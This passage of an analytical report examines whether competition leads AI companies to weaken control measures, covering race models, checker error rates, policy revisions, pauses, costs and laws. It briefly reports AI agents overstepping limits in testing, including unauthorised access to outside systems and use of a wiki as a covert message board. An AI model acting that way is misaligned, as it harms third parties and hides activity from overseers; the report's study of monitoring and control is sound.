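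*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, two companies choose how fast to advance, and getting too far ahead of safety research risks a disaster that permanently ends both companies' profits. Both race when the risk is low, at least one sometimes holds back out of self-interest when the risk is high, and either outcome is possible in between. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar result with simpler assumptions. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side prefers to pause once the risk exceeds 10%, provided it is sure the other side will pause too.

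These results apply to control measures only if executives believe that dropping them could end their own business. An agent that deletes a folder or books the wrong flight doesn't threaten the company's survival, so everyday accidents belong in the low-risk case, where both companies race. Fudenberg and Koh find that companies are more tempted to abandon restraint when their capabilities are hidden, because they can build a lead before anyone responds. Hidden cuts to control would probably have the same effect. Armstrong and colleagues found that information raised the risk, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they cannot respond to each other.

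*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) splits the incentive to race into impatience, harm that falls on others, and the contest itself. In the two-company example, neither harm to others nor the contest would be enough alone to make a company drop its control measures. It would keep them if it had no business to win, or if it bore all the harm it caused.

Competition can also push companies towards safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies pay for the chatbot's mistakes, so an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from the others. The agencies therefore generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it receives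 only part of the benefit. The paper assumes that safety spending never makes the model less useful, and it leaves out catastrophes. Many control measures make a product slower or more annoying, so the result applies best to checks that prevent common, costly mistakes and rarely block legitimate use.

These are all theories, and experiments are rare. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), people played a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, capped at 10%, 60% or 90%. The study's preregistered predictions failed. Players chose unsafe moves about as often when the cap was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitudes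 to risk didn't predict their choices.

When Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data from 338 players, they found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. The evidence that falling behind had the same effect is weaker, despite the paper's title, because the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Players often took the risk even though they bore all of it themselves, so making companies bear a larger share of the harm may not be enough to make them careful. However, people playing a short game are a rough stand-in for a company with lawyers and a board.

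### Do users leave over delay, refusals or weaker answers?

Many people could switch easily because they already use more than one assistant. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed chatbot users in late 2025 and found that 82% had used at least two in the past six months. It recruited mostly through technology forums, so the figure is probably too high for the general public. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* suggests more loyalty, but its data cover only whether people had used each product at least once. Of those surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT, 48% Gemini and 30% Copilot. These add up to 161%, so at least 30% of people had used more than one of the three.

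If one assistant refuses a question, a user who has two can ask the other, and the first company still keeps the subscriber. Businesses that buy access to models behave similarly. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the share of firms using several models rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, though most of those firms still gave one model over 90% of their work.

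Awan and colleagues also asked what frustrated people most. Of 170 answers, 22% were about invented facts, 15% about refusals and filters, and 8% about slow responses. The survey doesn't show how many of the people who complained stopped using their chatbot. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, offers a partial test of whether looser rules attract users, because its users rated its content policy as their main reason for choosing it. However, only 26 people gave that rating. In February 2026, 8% of US adults said they ever used Grok, compared with 44% for ChatGPT, the market leader, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Looser rules seem to attract some people, but not most.

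Delay alone probably makes few customers switch products. On the French site compar:IA, people asked about as many follow-up questions after a typical wait of 40 seconds as after a short one. Products also offer faster modes, which can keep impatient users from leaving. One person interviewed for *One Is Not Enough* (2026) used Gemini's thinking mode for logical work and its fast mode to change a single word. Another stayed with Gemini for hobbies because it already had information about their love of birds, and teaching a new assistant would have taken too much effort.

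Weaker answers look more dangerous for a company. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025, none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, had existed that February. Buyers there switch quickly when something better or cheaper appears. A fallback that removes half of a new model's lead, as the safeguards on Fable 5.1 may have done on one programming test, could remove part of the reason to buy the model. But most of the work on OpenRouter goes to models well below the best available, so many customers might not notice the loss.

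The effect also depends on how often the same person gets a weaker answer. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (2026) models a subscriber who gives up on a task after several poor answers and cancels after giving up on several tasks. The model is theoretical and has no data on real cancellations, but it fits the Fable 5 launch, where the average loss was small while biologists had good reason to leave.

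Control measures can also lose a company customers by raising its prices. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 20% of 69 paying ChatGPT users said they would switch to a competitor if the price rose by 25%. If the response were proportional, a 5% rise would lead 4% to switch, slightly more than the 3% of sales in the example. People often overstate what they would do in such surveys. For business users, Demirer and colleagues estimate that when one seller of a model raises its price by 5%, use of the model through that seller falls by slightly more than 5%. Those buyers can get the identical model from another seller, so customers choosing between different assistants are probably less sensitive to price.

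Some people avoid the developer's checks entirely by running an open model, which anyone can download. Open models' share of use on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell to 25% by December. They cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, so price probably explains most of their appeal. If many of these buyers wanted to escape checks, open models would presumably have kept a larger share at that price.

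None of this research shows how many customers leave because of a control measure. A broad filter that often weakens answers could plausibly cost a company 3% of its sales, but a two-second check before an agent sends an email probably would not.

### What people say about safety and what they choose

In February 2026, 63% of Americans told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. Yet a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. The two groups may barely overlap, and Pew's question was about the pace of AI, not the checks in people's own software. A person can also consistently think AI is advancing too quickly and bypass the checks, because turning them off gives the user all of the convenience and only part of the risk, and one user's caution does almost nothing to slow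 the industry.

People sometimes switch apps on principle. On February 28, 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026). Anthropic had just lost its own Pentagon contract after refusing to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Claude became the most popular app in the country, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

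The episode shows that a reputation for setting limits can win customers within days. It is less clear how many of them stayed. Between February and July, the share of Americans who preferred ChatGPT to other AI tools fell by 5.9 percentage points, while the share who preferred Google's Gemini rose by 6.8, according to eMarketer's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* (2026). Google was not the company that had refused the Pentagon, so much of the lasting change probably had other causes. The dispute also made national news, and a quiet cut to an agent's monitoring would not.

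### Why a company might keep control anyway

Much of the harm that control measures prevent would fall on the company's own customers, who lose files, money or time when an agent goes wrong. Suppose customers in the two-company example suffer $250 million of the $500 million in harm. If refunds or lost business cost the company half of that, it bears $125 million, or 25% of the total harm, which is enough to make it keep the measures.

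Business customers add to the pressure to keep control measures because they have more to lose than consumers and can put conditions on a purchase. In Tsoy's model, they bear the losses from every mistake the AI makes. Some also want tighter limits than the product requires, as Garner Health did when it kept messages out of automatic approval. Consumers may benefit from checks that a company built for its business customers, but only if both use the same system.

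Accidents also damage reputations. Askell and colleagues point out that a company has good reason to avoid accidents if it expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. They add that the people who run and work for AI companies care about more than profit, and that this will usually favour caution.

All these incentives are strongest for accidents that are frequent, visible and easy to trace. If dropping control causes 1,000 accidents a year that cost $500,000 each, customers will complain and journalists will write about them, and the company could easily bear 25% of the $500 million. Suppose instead that dropping control adds a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $50 trillion. The expected harm is again $500 million a year, but a company worth $500 billion cannot lose more than its entire value, so its own expected loss is $5 million, or 1% of the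 harm. If each company bears only 1% of the harm, both companies in the example would rather drop control, even if each could be sure that the other would keep it.

Askell and colleagues also note in a footnote that a company whose losses stop at what it can pay will probably give too little weight to the worst outcomes. A company therefore gains much more in the market by stopping an overeager agent from deleting a customer's files than by guarding against a model that hides its intent until it can do serious damage.

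### Checks that customers never see working

Customers can reward a better checker only if they can recognise one. Suppose an agent without a checker does something seriously harmful in one session out of 10,000, and a checker cuts this to one in 50,000. Someone who uses the agent for 500 sessions a year has a 95% chance of avoiding such an accident that year without the checker, and a 99% chance with it. Either way, the user will probably conclude that the product is safe. If the checker also causes a false block once in 50 sessions, the user will see about ten a year.

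Published tests don't solve the problem yet. Anthropic's own tests of auto mode and the independent test by Ji and colleagues gave very different miss rates, and a buyer would have to study both to understand why. Visible measures can also look more effective than they are. A permission prompt makes a product seem safe, even if most people approve it by habit.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) builds this uncertainty into a race model by assuming that the public sometimes discovers unsafe development and then refuses to buy the product. In the example, suppose a company that drops control wins no business if people find out. The company then gains from dropping control only if the chance of discovery is below 62.5%. The chance may be higher than that for a filter that customers run into every day, but it is probably much lower for a monitor that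 runs in the background, at least until something goes wrong.

Dropping a background monitor might attract no new customers, because customers never noticed it, but the company would still save $20 million. If people traced only 2% of the harm back to the company, it would lose $10 million and come out $10 million ahead without taking any business from its rival. It could then spend the saving on lower prices or higher usage limits, which customers would notice.

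## Have companies weakened control measures under pressure?

Several of the checks companies place around their models now interrupt users less than they did at launch. The companies may have given up protection to keep customers, but better checks would also interrupt users less.

### Telling a cheaper measure from a weaker one

A better checker and a looser setting both reduce false blocks, but the looser setting also increases misses. The table shows the strict and middle settings from the first section's invented example, along with a better checker.

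| Version | Misses (of 100 harmful actions) | False blocks (of 10,000 harmless actions) |
|---|---|---|
| Original checker | 5 | 500 |
| Same checker, looser setting | 15 | 100 |
| Better checker | 5 | 100 |
| Better checker, looser setting | 10 | 30 |

The company could truthfully say it had cut false blocks by 80% with either the looser setting or the better checker, but the looser setting lets through three times as many harmful actions. In the last row, the company has improved its checker and used the improvement to make the product more convenient, but the measure is weaker than before because misses have doubled. Changes like this are probably common, since a company that improves a checker also has to choose a setting for it.

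To tell these cases apart, outsiders need both error rates from before and after the change, measured on the same actions. The test must also include enough harmful actions. If it includes 100, a rise from five misses to ten could easily be chance, but if it includes 1,000, a rise from 50 to 100 almost certainly isn't.

A company can also weaken a measure without changing either error rate. A checker that misses 10% of the harmful actions it reviews lets 10 out of 100 through if it reviews everything. If it reviews only half of all actions, and the harmful ones are spread evenly, 55 get through. The company would therefore have to publish the share of actions it checks and what happens after a flag. It should also disclose changes to its definition of harm, since a narrower definition alone can lower the reported miss rate. It can do all this without publishing the harmful actions that the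 checker missed.

### The narrower biology filter

The August change to Fable 5's biology filter cut fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, but that figure does not measure how many dangerous requests the filter misses. Suppose the old filter sent 10,000 requests a month to the weaker model, and ten of them were dangerous. The new filter would send 1,500, which could include all ten dangerous requests or only two.

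The way Anthropic made the change suggests that most of the reduction came from a better filter. Retraining a filter on more detailed rules can reduce both kinds of error, and the riskiest topics still went to a weaker model. But the launch filter was so broad that it could also catch dangerous requests its designers hadn't thought of, and a narrower filter is less likely to catch them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to filters against chemical and biological weapons that are at least as robust as its first ones. Those first filters came before Fable 5, so the August filter could be weaker than the launch filter and still meet the commitment.

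The company has also become better at finding what its filters miss. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system that looks for weaknesses in its biological weapons filters. Anthropic compared the system with programmes that rewarded outsiders for finding such weaknesses between April and September 2026. In October it announced that it had met its goal of finding at least as much as the outsiders had found combined. This result compares two ways of searching, so it doesn't show whether the change in August weakened the filters. Running the same search on the filters from before and after the change would largely settle that.

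The later reduction in cybersecurity interventions is at least partly easier to classify, because the company openly announced a looser rule that let the model look for software vulnerabilities.

### Claude Code's new default

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, it replaced the user's review of the agent's actions with another check. Whether this reduced protection depends on how carefully the user had been reviewing those actions and on what kind of mistake the agent makes.

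Auto mode caught 89% of the plainly dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, compared with 13.6% for the human testers. In the independent test with vague maintenance requests, it stopped about 30% of the unauthorised actions that it checked. Suppose careful readers would catch 95% of the harmful actions in either test and everyone else would catch 10%. To do better than auto mode on average, manual approval would then need at least 93% of users to be careful readers for the plainly dangerous commands, and about 23% for the vague requests.

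The published figures don't show how many real users read carefully or how well they would do on the vague requests, and they don't include a false-block rate for people. A trial that gave the same ordinary and vague tasks to real users and to auto mode could fill most of these gaps.

The new default therefore probably reduced protection mainly for careful users who give vague instructions, and increased it for people who used to approve by habit or bypass the checks.

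### OpenAI's permission to adjust

Written safety policies are another kind of evidence, because some state when a company may relax its requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced a clause saying that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements.

Under the conditions OpenAI set, it would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

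Critics of the clause included Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival (Fortune, 2025). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an essay on an online forum, argued more broadly that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The essay also noted that cybersecurity was the only category in which a dangerous capability triggered safeguards against misalignment.

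The condition about overall risk makes some sense for misuse safeguards. If a rival already gives attackers the same dangerous help, a company that refuses them may prevent few attacks, so relaxing its filter may add little harm. The argument is much weaker for control measures. If a rival's unchecked agents cause 100 accidents a year, a company that removes its own checks adds more accidents to those 100. A company could therefore use a clause written for both kinds of safeguard to justify cutting control measures, even though the reasoning behind the clause doesn't support that.

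OpenAI neither invoked nor withdrew the clause in its main statements on Astra's safeguards, published on August 18 and September 1, 2026. In May, OpenAI had said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI could use the rewrite to drop the clause or limit it to misuse.

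Google DeepMind made a similar reservation in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, writing that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Anthropic's dropped promise to pause

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out the safety measures required at each level of capability. Anthropic had promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. The new policy dropped that unconditional promise.

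Anthropic told Business Insider that its decision to relax its safety promise reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In the policy itself, Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company adds that this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It was therefore responding to competition it expected rather than to a particular rival's conduct.

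Competition was only one reason for the revision. The person who led it wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that he had pushed for the change for about a year. He believed some old requirements were distorting the company's safety work, and he welcomed the new public risk reports and moves towards outside review.

Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure was an oversimplification but didn't seem wrong. He reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make one if Anthropic couldn't. A LessWrong essay also titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that Anthropic would presumably decide for itself whether it had made the "strong argument" for safety that the new policy calls for. The essay accepts that letting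 governments decide is also dangerous, since they could use a veto over new models as leverage.

The new policy still promises delays, but the promises depend on what rivals do. They apply to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead with such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safety, again delaying if necessary. If some competitors are careless, Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

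In the two-company example from the previous section, this amounts to a promise to keep control measures if the rival keeps them. Such a promise can help keep both companies from dropping them. But it works only if each company can see what the other is doing, and Anthropic expects often to lack the information to know which case applies.

The revision affects consumer products less than the debate about it might suggest. The policy covers catastrophic risks, so it sets no standard for a checker that stops an agent from deleting someone's photographs. It also makes firmer commitments on misuse than on control. Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its filters against chemical and biological weapons, but for misaligned models in high-stakes settings it commits mainly to describing its monitoring and the remaining risk. Anthropic expects the danger from such models to arise first inside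 AI companies. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise treats catastrophic harm from outside use as unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

The policy does include a useful disclosure requirement. If a risk report describes a safety measure, Anthropic must either keep to that description or track and report noteworthy changes. It publishes these reports every three to six months, so the public could learn of a weakened measure months after the change. Version 3.4, which contains this requirement, was still current on December 2, 2026.

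### Delays that companies accepted

Companies have also slowed down for safety when rivals had not. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns. OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing once it judged a model's cybersecurity risk to be "Critical", so the episode suggests that a written rule can still influence a company under competitive pressure. The Hugging Face incident weeks earlier had added urgency.

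From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described it as the second pause in three months. During the pause, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model.

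Anthropic saw no need for a pause of its own in August, saying that its safeguards prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require one. It cited a 186-page risk report. That judgement could be sound, because a company with better safeguards has less reason to stop. But a company reluctant to lose time would say the same thing, and the disagreement cannot show which explanation is right.

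In November, Anthropic accepted delays too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reported that the company had also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic's shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. A one-day rise could have several causes, but investors did not immediately punish the delay.

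*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but argues that a "Race to the Top", in which caution can benefit a company, can counteract it. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates. This pressure could extend to background monitoring, which customers never see but job candidates can ask about. The evidence is Amodei's own account, and he has an interest in presenting his company's strategy as successful.

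Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models also favors caution by ranking human control above finishing a task. An agent would have to leave a job unfinished if it could finish only by ignoring an instruction to stop. The draft shows what Microsoft intends, but not how its products behave when a customer is waiting.

The pauses concern the development of new models, so they are weak evidence about checks in products already on sale. A company can delay its next model while loosening the checker on its current one. The August pause also affected customers less than the word "pause" suggests, because OpenAI still expected to ship new models soon and said the delay affected later releases, according to The Next Web. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is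 to verify.

### How much can be traced to competition?

Anthropic cited competition as one reason for dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI's clause lets it respond similarly to a less careful rival. Both cases concern written rules for the most serious risks. They show that competition changes what companies are willing to promise, but they don't show that it made any product's checker miss more.

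The changes to products have other documented causes. Anthropic retrained the biology filter after customers complained about Fable 5's fallbacks. Claude Code users approved nearly every prompt, and Anthropic had built a checker that could take over the approvals. OpenAI also tuned its monitor for long sessions to interrupt less often. It says this did not weaken protection, but confirming that would require miss rates from before and after the change.

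User complaints and competition are partly linked, because a complaint matters more to a company when the customer can leave. Even without rivals, Anthropic would probably have changed the biology filter and introduced the new Claude Code default, because a company gains nothing from giving a weaker answer to a question about a blood test, or from having an agent wait all night for someone to approve a harmless command. Competition may have affected how quickly Anthropic made these changes, but their timing alone cannot show that.

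No public evidence in these cases establishes that competition made a company weaken a control measure in a consumer product. This is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders could not detect a quiet cut to background monitoring.

GPT-6 Astra may provide a better test. OpenAI expected the model's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wants in the long run, and it plans to keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. If it publishes miss rates from before and after those adjustments, outsiders will be able to tell whether OpenAI improved the monitoring or merely loosened it.

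## Who pays for the measures, and who could require them of every company?

The pressure to cut a measure depends partly on who pays for it. A rule that applied to every company would change both who pays and what a company could gain by cutting the measure.

### Who pays for the computing

The AI developer pays for control measures first, but can pass the cost on to users. The checker behind auto mode in Claude Code uses a small number of extra tokens for each action it reviews, and users used to pay for them. On August 7, 2026, a week before auto mode became the default, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for these tokens. It planned to do the same within about a month for enterprise customers and for developers who pay by use. Billing people for a check they hadn't chosen would have been awkward, and making it free also gives them one less reason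 to turn it off.

OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, and the company said in August that it would not pass the cost on to customers, The Next Web reported. OpenAI was referring to monitoring of internal research, so the statement may not apply to checks in ChatGPT or Codex.

Customers can pay for control measures without seeing a separate charge on their bill. Suppose a $20 monthly plan uses $10 of computing, and checks add 20%, or $2. The company can accept a smaller margin, raise the price to $22, or hold its costs at $10 by cutting the usage limit by about 17%, which few subscribers would connect with the checks.

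When computing is scarce, a check also uses capacity that could have served someone else. At an overhead of 20%, five monitored sessions need as much computing as six unmonitored ones. In September OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because of heavy demand for Astra, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Monitoring uses the same supply of processors, though it may have had little to do with that decision.

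### When a company can pass the cost on

How much of a cost a company can pass on to customers depends largely on whether its rivals have the same cost. In a textbook model of competition, *n* similar companies each decide how much to sell, and the price falls steadily as total sales rise. If serving a customer costs every company $1 more, the price rises by *n*/(*n* + 1) dollars, but if only one company's cost rises, the price rises by 1/(*n* + 1) dollars. With three companies, the price rises by 75 cents if all of them add a check that costs $1 per customer, and by 25 cents if only one does.

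A rule that binds every company would therefore move most of the running cost of checks from companies to their customers. It would also give companies that already pay for checks a commercial reason to want it. The model assumes that the companies' products are interchangeable, but AI assistants are not, so a company with loyal customers could probably pass on more of the cost without a rule than the model predicts. The model also covers only costs that grow with use. The salaries of the engineers who build a checker don't rise with each new customer, so they affect the price less directly.

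For now, investors are covering part of the cost at OpenAI. The company had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Suppose it spent $4 billion that quarter on inference and monitored half of that at an overhead of 20%. Monitoring would then cost $400 million, less than 4% of the loss, and cutting it would hardly change the company's results. But OpenAI does not expect to make a profit before 2030, and a company trying to become profitable will look for many savings of that size, including ones that customers won't notice.

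### Who pays more than their share

People in professions whose requests are often blocked pay the same subscription as everyone else and get less for it. Suppose a biologist pays $100 a month for the strongest model, but half of their requests go to a weaker one that costs $20. They pay $80 extra for the stronger model and get it half the time, so about $40 a month is wasted. Control measures would put people whose agents often take risky actions, such as someone who manages a company's servers, in the same position.

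Outsiders bear the harm when control measures are missing or fail. Hugging Face is the best-known case, but the Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists several others. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki to use as a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broke into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and Google revealed that Gemini had hacked three companies in tests in May.

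These failures show that an agent can harm people outside the company using it, but many happened in testing, so they don't show how often agents in consumer products do this. A customer who dislikes an agent's record can choose another supplier. A company hacked by someone else's agent never chose that agent's supplier, so it depends on the law or the developers' goodwill for protection.

### What the laws in force require

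In the two-company example, both companies would be better off if a law made them keep their control measures than if they both dropped them. Such a law would have to require working checks in products, but most current laws mainly require companies to disclose what they do.

The European Union's AI Act requires more than disclosure for the most serious risks. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A voluntary code of practice, which describes one way to comply, lists loss of control as one of these risks. The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

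OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the code and California's law. Under the framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until further measures reduce that risk enough. The company itself judges what is acceptable, and it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as exploratory. The framework is concerned with severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The AI Act can therefore require control measures in a deployed product, but an agent that empties one customer's photo folder causes far too little harm to trigger that duty.

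The Act also requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Ordinary shopping and programming assistants mostly fall outside that category. In late 2025 the European Commission said most of the high-risk provisions would start to apply in August 2026 and August 2027, though it has proposed postponing them.

Officials also need enough access to tell whether a check works. In March 2026 the Commission drafted rules for its proceedings under the Act. The Future of Life Institute (2026) pointed out that outside evaluators can usually only send a model requests and read its answers, without seeing its internal activity. Such an evaluator could count false blocks in a product but would learn little about monitoring that runs in the background.

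California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The developer decides what the framework contains, but the state can fine it for not following its own framework. The law makes a published promise to monitor agents binding, but a company can limit its obligations by promising little.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and also relies mainly on disclosure. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Illinois has since passed frontier safety legislation. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI welcomes the three states' laws as steps towards a common baseline.

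The size of the fines also matters. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. In the two-company example, dropping control is worth $50 million a year, so a single fine would hardly affect the decision. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. That fine would outweigh the $50 million if the company thought its chance of paying it in a given year was more than one in six. The real chance may well be lower, since few outsiders can detect a cut to background monitoring.

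In September, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told the US Senate that transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. The coalition wanted the government to write those standards rather than the companies.

### Three proposals before Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

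The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The original July version had sponsors from both parties and required independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version still sets no binding federal safety standards.

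Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. Schiff had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that only legislation could make every company accept independent monitors.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors released a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and models would have to meet government safety standards before internal or external use. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The regulator could also require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues discuss that power mainly as a way to limit automated AI research, so it may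 not apply to consumer products such as shopping agents.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Control in products, or disclosure? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Fines possible since August | Control, but only for severe risks and largely on the developer's own terms |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure, plus a duty to follow the published framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Mainly disclosure |
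| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Mainly disclosure and audits, though the government could block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before release, which could depend on control |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government safety standards, which could include control |

Approval before release doesn't guarantee that checks stay in place, because a model could pass its tests with a strict checker and the company could loosen the checker a month later. The law would have to cover later changes, for example by requiring the company to report the checker's error rates and the share of actions the checker reviews for as long as the product is on sale.

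Another problem is that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, although the government would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Meanwhile, without a new law, the White House's SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

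A narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would directly require one form of control. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in some emergencies. Because a kill switch does almost nothing in normal use, it costs users almost nothing then, but it also can't replace a checker that stops one bad payment out of a million good ones.

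The companies disagree about how strict the law should be. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, gives OpenAI's position that developers should have to monitor for misaligned behaviour and demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place. That would be a real control requirement, and OpenAI already largely meets it. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticised it as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and as arguably making it harder to stop a dangerous release.

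### Could the companies agree among themselves?

Companies could also agree among themselves to adopt the measures, without waiting for Congress. In September, OpenAI said it was working on safety steps with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

On November 30, OpenAI made a more specific proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to stop at each of a series of thresholds until they showed that their safeguards were adequate. The first test would concern how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests judging when a model has reached a threshold partly by perplexity, a measure of how well the model predicts text. It argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground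 to its rivals, as in the two-company example.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what evidence would pass the monitoring test. Perplexity could help show when a test is due, but not whether the monitoring works. The proposal also concerns the development of new models. Requiring effective monitoring before a model reached consumers would help them, but it would not stop a company from reviewing fewer actions once the model was on sale.

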